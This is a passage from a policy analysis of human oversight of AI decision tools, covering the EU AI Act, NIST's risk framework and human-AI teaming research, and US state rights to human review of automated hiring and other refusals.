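The framework also separates the people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee it. In one example, radiologists and emergency doctors use software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits these doctors' decisions, and clinical safety officers, who monitor the software for changes in performance. Gaube and colleagues assign overseers at least three roles. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic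 overseers follow results over longer periods and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

One person can sometimes do the task and oversee it. A recruiter who stops a mistaken refusal is overseeing the tool in real time, but she would need a colleague to compare all 1,000 scores, and probably another with the power to insist that the vendor fix the tool. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to suitable people but does not divide up these roles. An employer could therefore assign oversight only to recruiters and leave the separate duty to monitor the system to any employee with time to do it.

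By this definition, oversight that never reduces harm is ineffective, however well equipped the overseers are. The Act also refers to effective oversight, but Article 14 specifies only the abilities that overseers must have. The framework's criterion is the better guide to whether oversight is worth having, but is harder to apply. To measure the harm that a recruiter prevented, an authority would need to know how many of the 950 rejected applicants deserved an interview, and usually nobody knows that.

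### The vendor designs the oversight, but the employer staffs it

A provider can build a well-designed override button but cannot control who uses it. One deployer may assign an experienced recruiter with an hour for every dozen applications, while another may assign a temporary worker with a daily quota. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. Critics can therefore fairly ask how a provider is supposed to guarantee effective oversight.

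The Act makes employers responsible for their own duties, and they can be fined for failing to meet them. This works only if employers know they have these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes a common misconception that they are "the vendor's job".

Vendors also have more influence than the criticism suggests, because employers must follow the vendor's instructions for using the tool. A vendor could instruct its customers to spend at least two minutes on every application that the tool would reject, which for 950 applications would take nearly 32 hours. But a vendor that markets its tool as a way to save time has little reason to write such an instruction, especially if its competitors do not. A minimum level of staffing would therefore probably have to come from a standard or an authority.

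### AI agents and the missing moment of decision

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a tool that produces an output for a person to use. An AI agent instead carries out a task in many steps with little or no human involvement. A hiring agent might search professional networks, choose whom to contact, answer questions, screen the replies and book interviews. A person it never contacts gets neither a score nor a refusal. The recruiter then has no output of the usual kind to override, and the person will not know there was anything to ask about under Article 86.

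Having a person approve every step would be impractical. If the agent takes 30 steps for each of 1,000 candidates and the recruiter spends ten seconds on each approval, the approvals will take her about 83 hours. In that time she could read every application and would learn more about the candidates. After a few hundred approvals, she might well start approving steps without checking them.

Article 14 offers a partial answer. It requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's autonomy, so the provider of an agent should have to do more than the provider of a scoring tool. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. For example, a provider could prevent the agent from sending any refusal until a person has approved it, which would restore a human decision at a step that is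 hard to undo. However, the provider must choose such steps in advance, and an earlier one may matter more. If the agent contacts 200 of 5,000 people, it has excluded 96 per cent of them before anyone receives a refusal.

The power to stop the system is also less useful for a hiring agent than for a machine such as a robot arm, which can halt in a safe position. If a recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 400 of 950 refusals, some of those 400 applicants may have accepted other jobs by the time the employer writes to them again.

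Gaube and colleagues count agents that act across multiple steps among the developments that require new forms of oversight. Of the three oversight roles they describe, the systemic one seems the most promising for such agents. An analyst could find a bias by comparing the people the agent contacted with those it passed over, even if no one had noticed a problem at any single step. To make this comparison possible, the provider would have to design the agent to record whom it passed over as well as what it did.

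Official texts so far contain little on this. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists agentic systems among the topics of the Commission's draft guidelines, but those guidelines concern only whether a system is high-risk. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies that assessment bodies are qualified to examine. Neither the draft guidelines nor the amendments specify at which steps a person must be able to intervene.

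## Human-AI teaming in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, and authorities can fine companies that fall short. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no such sanctions. In it, NIST asks organisations to work out how people and an AI system should share a task, and leaves most of the answers to them. It does so because it sees the people and the system as a team, and a badly arranged team can do worse than either member alone.

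### What the framework recommends about people

The framework has four functions. "Govern" concerns policies, responsibilities and training throughout the organisation. Under "map", an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It then tests and tracks those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"), which can mean not using the system at all. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into numbered outcomes. An organisation may adopt only some of these outcomes, as they are not a checklist.

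Five of the outcomes bear most directly on oversight. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Outcome | What should be in place | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Clear, documented roles and lines of communication for managing AI risks | A named person whom recruiters tell when scores look wrong |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that define and separate the roles in human-AI configurations and in oversight | A written rule on whether the recruiter or the software decides, and on who watches the results |
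| MAP 3.4 | A way to define and assess operators' proficiency with the system | A test of whether recruiters can explain what a score of 41 means |
| MAP 3.5 | Oversight processes that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented | A monthly look at all the scores, and a check on whether it finds anything |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that does not perform as intended | A manager who can stop the scoring, and another way to sort applications |

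NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" for how people and an AI system divide tasks and authority. Among the numbered outcomes, the term appears only in GOVERN 3.2, which is under a heading about workforce diversity. An employer looking for advice on oversight could easily miss it there.

Human-AI configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual. The hiring software might automatically reject everyone who scores below 60. It might decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to the recruiter, or she might decide every case and treat the score as a second opinion. NIST does not rank these arrangements and accepts that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, need no human oversight.

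MAP 3.5 calls for organizations to assess their human oversight process as well as document it. An employer whose policy reads "recruiters check the scores" has defined a process but does not know whether it works. However, MAP 3.5 does not specify how to assess the process or what result would be good enough.

An appendix to the 2023 framework describes issues in human-AI interaction that NIST considered unsettled. People bring their own biases to the design and use of a system, and an opaque system can make those biases worse. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their skills and preferences. In some tasks, such as perceptual judgements, the AI can amplify human bias until joint decisions are more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. But NIST thought organisations that accounted for such variation could achieve "complementarity and improved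 overall performance".

At the end of the appendix, NIST wanted more research on how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI system's output. It also suggested collecting data on how often people overrule deployed systems, and why. The reasons matter as much as the frequency. If a recruiter overrules 10 scores out of 1,000, the tool may be excellent or she may have stopped checking the scores. Her notes on those 10 cases, and on some of the 990 she left unchanged, would help show which explanation is right.

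### The National Academies report on teaming

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had reviewed decades of research on such questions a year earlier in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied how much of a simulated task the machine performed. More automation generally improved results while the system worked, but left people less able to cope when it failed.

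The report calls one version of this the "automation conundrum". The more a system does and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Automation also draws their attention elsewhere, since its usual purpose is to free people for other work. Greater transparency does not solve this, because an on-screen explanation helps only once somebody is looking at it.

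The committee concluded that AI causes the fewest problems of this kind when it helps people understand a situation, and the most when it carries out a whole function, from gathering data to acting. On this view, software that highlights an applicant's relevant experience is easier to oversee than software that scores her and sends the refusal. Partly automating a task keeps people better informed than fully automating it, but generally not enough to make up for losing track of what is happening.

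Some researchers object that scales of automation treat people and machines as interchangeable. The report rejects this objection, relying partly on work by Mica Endsley, who chaired the committee. A better reason for caution about the report is that it focuses on military operations. A pilot may have seconds to take over from a failing system, so losing track of events can be fatal. A recruiter can be just as inattentive, but she has more time to recover because she can reopen a file the next morning.

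In April 2022, while NIST's framework was still a draft, Endsley (2022) sent an email, *Comments on AI Framework*, asking NIST to take account of the report. She warned that low vigilance puts overseers out of the loop, and that the human side of AI goes far beyond explainability and bias. She also said that people need the mechanisms and training to intervene effectively. MAP 3.4 and MANAGE 2.4 fit that last request well, though this does not establish that her email prompted them. The appendix on human-AI interaction neither cites the report nor mentions vigilance, although the warning about vigilance was arguably the most useful one for anyone writing an oversight policy.

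### The guidance NIST promised

NIST published a roadmap with the framework in January 2023. It listed guidance on "human factors and human-AI teaming" among its priorities and said it intended to investigate how to configure such teams to cause less harm. It made no firm commitment, because its involvement would depend partly on resources.

NIST paid for a series of National Academies workshops in June and July 2024. The organisers sought approaches that could go into a more detailed guidance document, and their brief repeated the roadmap's wording about human oversight almost exactly. The resulting proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), record individual speakers' views and are not a consensus report.

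Several speakers were uneasy about the phrase "human in the loop". Madeleine Clare Elish, who had written about moral crumple zones, asked a panel about its difficulties. The engineer Missy Cummings replied with a case in which people could monitor self-driving cars but not intervene in time to prevent a crash. Elish later called for research into the different humans and loops in an AI system, to make control meaningful. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the human in the loop must not become a "fig leaf" that prevents accountability for a tool's design, according to TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*.

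Other contributions concerned how AI changes the rest of a person's job. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Staff were left with only difficult calls, lost the breaks that easy ones had given them, and became more stressed. The same could happen to a recruiter whose software decides every clear case and leaves her only the borderline ones. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons why people keep quiet about safety concerns, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent. Her list helps answer NIST's question about whether people feel able to challenge a system, since a junior recruiter who doubts a score may still not want to question it when her director chose the software.

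The participants disagreed on how much control people need. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to prohibit AI from making consequential decisions about people unless someone can fully explain the reasoning and the person affected can meaningfully contest it. Ravi Parikh, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thought autonomous systems could bring significant benefits if experts helped design them for a specific purpose. The framework does not settle the matter. The National Academies report that NIST's Elham Tabassi told the final session that the framework recommends no safety thresholds because methods of assessing and reducing risk vary so much.

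The roadmap on NIST's website still describes the guidance on teaming as something NIST intends to investigate. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) The artwork for the announcement shows the same four functions. According to NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook of suggested actions, NIST will update the playbook after revising the framework. Until NIST adopts a final version, organisations that want to follow the framework still have the 2023 text.

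### Testing complementarity

Complementarity, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, means that a human and a machine together do better than either would alone. Researchers call it augmentation when the team does better than the human alone but not better than the machine alone.

One study shows the difference. Similar participants worked with equally accurate software to classify pictures of birds in one task and spot fake hotel reviews in another.

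| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the birds, people and software together were more accurate than either alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would have been right about 95 per cent of the time (both would be wrong in 0.19 × 0.27, or about 5 per cent, of cases). The team reached 90 per cent, so people must usually have known when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. With the hotel reviews, people alone did little better than guessing between two answers. They therefore had little basis for overruling software that was right 73 per cent of the time, and doing so made the team less accurate than the software alone.

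In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use this study to illustrate a much broader result. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever performed better alone, people or AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall would be 2.3 points.

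Results varied widely around the average. Teams outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. Teams also did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, than on creating content such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain of 0.19 on creative tasks was not. Neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected the teams' performance.

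In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an employer typically would with a scoring tool. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. They suggest giving people and the AI only the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments had divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

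Some of the average loss may come from the method. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard favours whichever was lucky in that experiment, so the standard is slightly too hard to beat, particularly in small experiments. This would not explain why the teams gained in one group of experiments and lost in another. A more serious limit of the experiments is that they measured only the outcomes the researchers chose. A recruiter who overrules a tool trained on biased hiring records may be right to do so, even if this makes predictions of whom the company would have hired less accurate.

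The software in those experiments is now old. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and it includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Without outliers it drops to 0.20, so it would be rash to conclude that teams have got worse since 2024.

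The new analysis gives more support for dividing the work, because teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons. Explanations, which made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as ideas for further experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Their checks on the agents were small. In one, a second AI system from a different developer re-examined the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

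If the 2024 pattern holds, complementarity will become harder to achieve as AI improves, because AI will outperform people at more tasks. Once a law requires a person to decide, an employer cannot use AI alone and needs to know only whether recruiters choose better with the tool than without it. A legislature still considering whether to require a person needs the comparison with AI alone, which would indicate how much the requirement would reduce accuracy.

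### The Swedish mammography trial

A large medical trial illustrates how easily researchers can leave out that second comparison. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software graded each scan by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

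Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it comes from ordinary screening rather than a laboratory. But the trial did not compare radiologists using AI with AI alone, so it cannot show complementarity. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

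A health service can adopt the arrangement without knowing any of this, because the arrangement found more cancers with less work. The service would need the missing comparison to decide whether a radiologist should keep reading the low-risk scans. Researchers could estimate this by applying a cut-off to the recorded risk grades and counting the cancers it would have missed, without letting software turn any woman away.

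### How a voluntary framework acquires force

An organisation can make NIST's recommendations binding on its own staff. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, links its requirements to six of the framework's outcomes, including GOVERN 2.1, GOVERN 3.2 and MANAGE 2.4. For each proposed use of AI, it requires clear rules on what someone must check, who may check it and who gives final approval.

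Oregon's "human review" happens before an output goes out, so it is closer to human intervention than to a second look at a finished decision. A responsible person must confirm that the output is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and must be willing to stand behind it. Oregon's test is whether the reviewer can honestly say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". For low-risk internal work, the reviewer need only scan the text and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. For repetitive jobs such as digitising documents, checking a sample may be enough. Signing a document or closing a ticket can often serve as the record of the review. Higher-risk uses require a more detailed account of the risks and concrete safeguards.

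These rules are practical enough for an agency to start using immediately, but they assign responsibility more firmly than they provide the means to exercise it. Oregon notes that a well-designed system gives sources and explanations, but sets no minimum time for a review. The six outcomes come only from "govern" and "manage", leaving out everything under "measure" and the assessment of reviewers' proficiency under MAP 3.4. An agency could therefore complete its paperwork without finding out whether its reviewers catch any errors.

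State laws can also reward companies for following NIST. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI or another recognised framework. The profile, a supplement to the main framework, lists twelve risks, including human-AI configuration, which covers over-reliance on AI. A company that wants the defence therefore has some reason to examine how its staff use AI output. But the reward is modest, because the Texas act bans only intentional discrimination, which few employers will discover through an internal review. Colorado's earlier AI law, since replaced, offered a similar defence that would have applied to more ordinary failures.

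In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place or stop using such a system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, operator training and suitable human oversight. They resemble NIST's outcomes, but the memorandum requires agencies to follow them regardless of the framework's status.

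M-25-21 also goes beyond human-AI teaming by requiring agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Someone refused a federal benefit could cite that requirement when asking an agency to reconsider. She might not be able to enforce it in court, however, because such memoranda direct the agencies and do not normally create rights for individuals.

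### Good joint performance and the rejected applicant

MEASURE 3.3 of NIST's framework calls for organisations to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use the results in evaluating the system. An appeal is therefore partly a source of data about the tool for the employer. It could also get the applicant who scored 41 an interview, but only if the employer has chosen to allow appeals.

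The two purposes can conflict. Suppose a recruiter and her software together decide 1,000 applications and get 50 wrong. One hundred rejected applicants ask for a review, and 10 of them were wrongly rejected. The reviewer corrects eight of those mistakes, but is also persuaded to reverse 15 correct rejections. The number of mistakes rises from 50 to 57.

If the standard is joint performance, the employer should improve the reviews or drop them. Huq, who cares about the total number of errors, would probably agree. But dropping the reviews would leave eight people who could have successfully challenged their rejections wrongly rejected. A right to review would let them insist on being heard even if the employer's overall results were better without reviews.

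## The right to human review after a refusal in US state law

The EU has had a right of this kind since 2018, and American states have borrowed from it unevenly. If a company makes a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the person affected to at least human intervention and a chance to express her point of view and contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must supply the safeguards. In the article, "human intervention" also covers a second look at a finished decision, which American laws call human review.

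Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests. If it ignores the request, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

An applicant cannot use Article 22(3) if a recruiter properly considered her application the first time. Colorado's right does not have this weakness, because software need only have materially influenced the decision.

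### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, already required a company to offer an appeal if it used a high-risk AI system to make an adverse decision, or as a substantial factor in making one. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. The company could withhold the appeal only when appealing was not in the person's best interest, for example because a delay might endanger their life. The company also had to state the principal reasons for the decision and let the person correct wrong data.

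The 2024 law did not define human review, so an employer might have argued that it was enough for a clerk to glance at the score and confirm it. But employers would have had little basis for refusing a review, since having someone read a job application is nearly always technically feasible, whatever it costs.

Nobody ever used this appeal, because the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, attributes the replacement to sustained political and legal pressure over the law's very broad duties. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department also filed a complaint. According to the law firm Proskauer, legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis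 signed it on 14 May.

Another law firm, Davis Polk, calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and says that it concentrates on transparency and disclosure about adverse outcomes. The new act keeps human review and defines it much better than the old one did, but also makes a review easier for a company to refuse.

### What makes a review meaningful

The act requires "meaningful human review" and defines it. The company designates the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A junior recruiter who can only recommend a second interview to her director therefore does not qualify.

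The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The act does not explain the term, but for a job applicant it presumably means her application, diploma and references rather than the data that the software extracted from them. This requirement matters most when the software misread something, such as the date on a diploma, because a reviewer who looks only at the extracted data will not notice the error. Since the evidence must be "available", the act does not clearly require the reviewer to look for evidence that nobody has supplied.

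Third, the reviewer must have training in how to conduct the review. The statute leaves the content of that training open.

The fourth requirement, that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", is the hardest to check. If she confirms the refusal of an applicant who scored 41, an outsider cannot tell whether she weighed the evidence or deferred to the score. A long run of confirmations could come from deference or from an accurate tool. The August draft of the state's rules treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, but this is a poor test because a reviewer can be persuaded to reverse a correct refusal.

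Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors behind it. Vendors need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets, but they must give employers instructions for human review where applicable. An employer can hardly provide a review that meets the definition if its vendor will not explain what determines the output, so it has reason to ask before signing the contract.

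### Who may review, and with what help

The statute does not require an independent reviewer. On its wording alone, the employer could assign the review to the recruiter who sent the refusal. The Colorado Department of Law tried to close this gap in its August draft. Under the draft, whenever feasible, the reviewer could be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

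These conditions suit a company with a large personnel department. In a charity with twelve staff, the director may have chosen the software, made the decision and supervised everyone who could review it. The words "whenever feasible" would excuse the charity from finding an independent reviewer, though its applicants arguably need one most.

The draft required the reviewer to have a level of understanding suited to the nature of the decision and the harm it did, and enough training in the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. Someone reviewing the rejection of a nurse would therefore need to know what a nursing qualification involves.

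The department revised the draft in October and again before the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney confirms that the adopted rules still provide that AI "may not assist" in the review and keep two of the draft's time limits. The conditions on independence and expertise come from the August text, so employers should check them against the adopted version. Crenshaw complained in October that the section on human review was still more prescriptive than the statute, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override. He omits the statute's provisions on primary evidence, information about the tool, and not defaulting to the tool's output.

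The ban on AI help prevents an employer from using one AI system to review a complaint about another. But a language model might have spotted the wrong diploma date faster than a tired reviewer. The ban may be narrower than it sounds, because the August draft barred only "ADMT" from the review. The act's definition of ADMT excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for certain kinds of human review. A reviewer could perhaps use software to translate a foreign diploma, but not to score the applicant again.

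The August draft was less strict about software elsewhere. It allowed a review to consist of repairing a faulty tool and running the decision again. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This may be sensible when a fixed threshold settles the matter, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires reviewers to consider primary evidence. If employers could do the same, an employer could answer the applicant who scored 41 by confirming that the software had correctly applied a cut-off of 60.

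### When an employer may refuse a review

A company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define this phrase, which could have swallowed the right. The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together:

- the type of review required;
- how much harm the refusal does;
- whether anyone can reverse it;
- how much a look at the primary evidence would add;
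- the company's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- whether qualified reviewers are available.

The company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. If the refusal was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The company could then avoid a review only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The draft's example is a property manager that declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because the software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. A law blog that Staney cites describes the adopted rules as giving human review a "commercial reasonableness roadmap", so some version of this guidance seems to have survived.

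A single job is probably not a basic human need in this sense, so the applicant would depend on the seven factors. Suppose that 95 of the 950 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour. The employer would need about 48 hours, well under the 83 that reading every application would have taken. It would struggle to call that unreasonable, especially if the tool had saved it more time than the reviews took. Its case would strengthen as more applicants asked, and would be much stronger if all 950 did, because the reviews would then take 475 hours.

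Some people have no right to human review even though the act lists their kind of decision. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to health insurers and health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. A hospital may therefore owe a review to a nurse whose job application it rejects, but generally not to a patient whose treatment an algorithm influenced. Schools and universities covered by the federal student records law may use their existing appeals process.

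### The applicant's ninety days

Suppose the employer rejects the applicant on 1 March 2027 and takes all the time allowed, while she responds to each message on the day it arrives. Staney gives the adopted time limits.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The employer sends a disclosure about the decision | 30 days after the decision | 31 March |
| The employer answers her request for more information | 15 days after the request | 15 April |
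| The employer confirms that it has received her request for a review | 10 days after the request | 25 April |
| The employer completes the review | 45 days after the same request | 30 May |

The process takes 90 days, or 75 if a job applicant asks for the review without waiting for more information. By then the employer has very likely hired someone else. The August draft required companies to suspend the refusal during the review "where possible". A landlord can let a tenant stay in her flat for another six weeks, but few employers will keep a job open that long, and the draft did not clearly require them to. A successful review may get the applicant only an apology and consideration for the next vacancy.

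The first message matters most because many people will not know until then that software played a part in the refusal. The statute requires the employer to describe the decision and the tool's role in it plainly, and to explain the person's rights. On request, the employer must also name the tool and its developer and give the types, categories and sources of the personal data, as far as the developer has supplied this information.

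She can ask for her data and correct factual errors. The statute does not let her correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she can dispute the diploma date but not her score of 41. The August draft required the employer to repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data if she asked for reconsideration. Correcting the date might raise her score from 41 to 63, above the cut-off, without any human judgement. A separate human review is more useful when the data are correct but the tool has not accounted for something, such as the two years she spent caring for her father.

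The draft required the reviewer to explain her decision by reference to the applicant's own evidence; a general account of how the tool works was not enough. The employer also had to record who the reviewer was, what evidence she had and when the review took place. Those times could show that a reviewer had spent only twenty seconds on each case. But neither the statute nor the draft gives the applicant a further appeal on the merits, and the employer has complied even if a trained reviewer considers everything and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

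### Reasons to contest

Someone who does not know why she was refused cannot tell the reviewer what to look at. The 2024 law required companies to state their principal reasons for a refusal, but the 2026 law does not. It does require the attorney general to clarify the content of the disclosures.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, argues that a right to review takes more than an invitation to appeal. The person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Kerry Thornhill, the master's student at the University of North Texas who wrote the comment, asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers actually considered.

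The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned in much the same way in February 2025 (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data, because without one nobody could effectively use the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision.

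Colorado's August draft met much of this demand. It required employers to give their principal reasons "with specificity", and a reference to internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the employer had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. The employer also had to disclose anything the tool had inferred from the data, such as an applicant's social class from her address.

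Crenshaw objected to several of these disclosures in the October draft. He thought that giving people their final scores could help competitors and fraudsters work out how a model operates, and wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. He also opposed requiring companies to name every source of personal data, including the sources used by their vendors' suppliers. An employer may well be unable to trace data that far, but an applicant whose record contains someone else's criminal conviction needs the name of the database, because she can't tell from the category "public records" whom to contact. His objection to disclosing scores is weaker in hiring, since a single number reveals little about a model and is often what the applicant most needs to know.

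### California's opt-out or appeal

A California business that offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out must designate a reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, knows how to interpret the tool's output and considers what the person submits.

With the opt-out, an applicant has to decide whether to avoid the tool before she knows how it will score her. She may also reasonably fear that an employer will look less kindly on people who ask for special treatment, although California prohibits retaliation. With the appeal, she can wait for the result and appeal only if she is rejected. An employer that expects many appeals may therefore prefer to offer the opt-out, even though it then needs another way to assess applicants who opt out.

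In hiring, the employer may not have to offer either. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an exception applies if the employer uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Similar exceptions cover tools that only allocate work or set pay.

The hiring exception is worded more narrowly than employers might expect. If the score of 41 estimates how long an applicant would stay in the job rather than her ability to do it, the exception should not apply. The employer also needs some evidence that the tool works, though an applicant has little way to check this.

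For tools that qualify, California has adopted something close to Huq's proposal to offer people a sound automated tool instead of a hearing. This does not help an applicant if a generally reliable tool misreads her diploma date, unless she can correct the date in time using her ordinary right under California privacy law.

### Minnesota, Connecticut and other states

Under Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, people can question the result of a significant decision about them that involved profiling, and learn the reason for it. If feasible, they can also learn what they could have done to get a different outcome. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. The law does not require a human to do the re-evaluation, so a landlord who rejected a rental applicant could run the software again on the corrected data.

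This may be all a tenant needs if she was rejected because of someone else's eviction record. It would help less if the record were accurate but the eviction had a good explanation, because software that counts evictions would reject her again.

Connecticut's privacy law has given people somewhat similar rights since July 2026, but limits re-evaluation with corrected data to housing decisions. A separate Connecticut act began to apply in October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that this act requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they give the advance notice that federal law requires for mass layoffs. The disclosure does not give a dismissed worker a review.

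Neither state's privacy law helps the applicant with a score of 41, because both exclude people acting in an employment context. So do most of the roughly twenty general privacy laws that American states have passed, with California the main exception. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, but it does not require a review. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to explain how a candidate can request an alternative selection process, but does not require them to provide one.

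### What happens if the employer ignores her

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the right to review, so a job applicant who gets no answer from the employer can complain to the attorney general's office but cannot sue under the act.

If the attorney general thinks a company can still correct the violation, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before going to court. An employer that ignored a request for review could therefore wait for the notice and then carry out the review it owed months earlier. The waiting period does not protect companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the requirement to wait expires at the start of 2030. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice and can carry a civil penalty of up to $20,000.

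How often companies face those penalties will depend on enforcement staff as well as the law. For the financial year 2026–27, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The department has other staff who can work on such cases, but the legislature evidently did not expect many cases. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many companies received time to correct a violation.

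### The complaint about cost and short notice

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general at the October hearing to allow more time and revisit the rules, citing the tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general adopted the rules 43 days before the act takes effect.

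The department had also fallen behind its own timetable. On the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, it promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the draft is dated 6 October, which left 20 days for comments. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or staged deadlines. He also criticised the department for not publishing any quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Attorney General Phil Weiser had said only that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind future decisions. This objection is stronger because Weiser cannot serve a third consecutive term and leaves office in January 2027.

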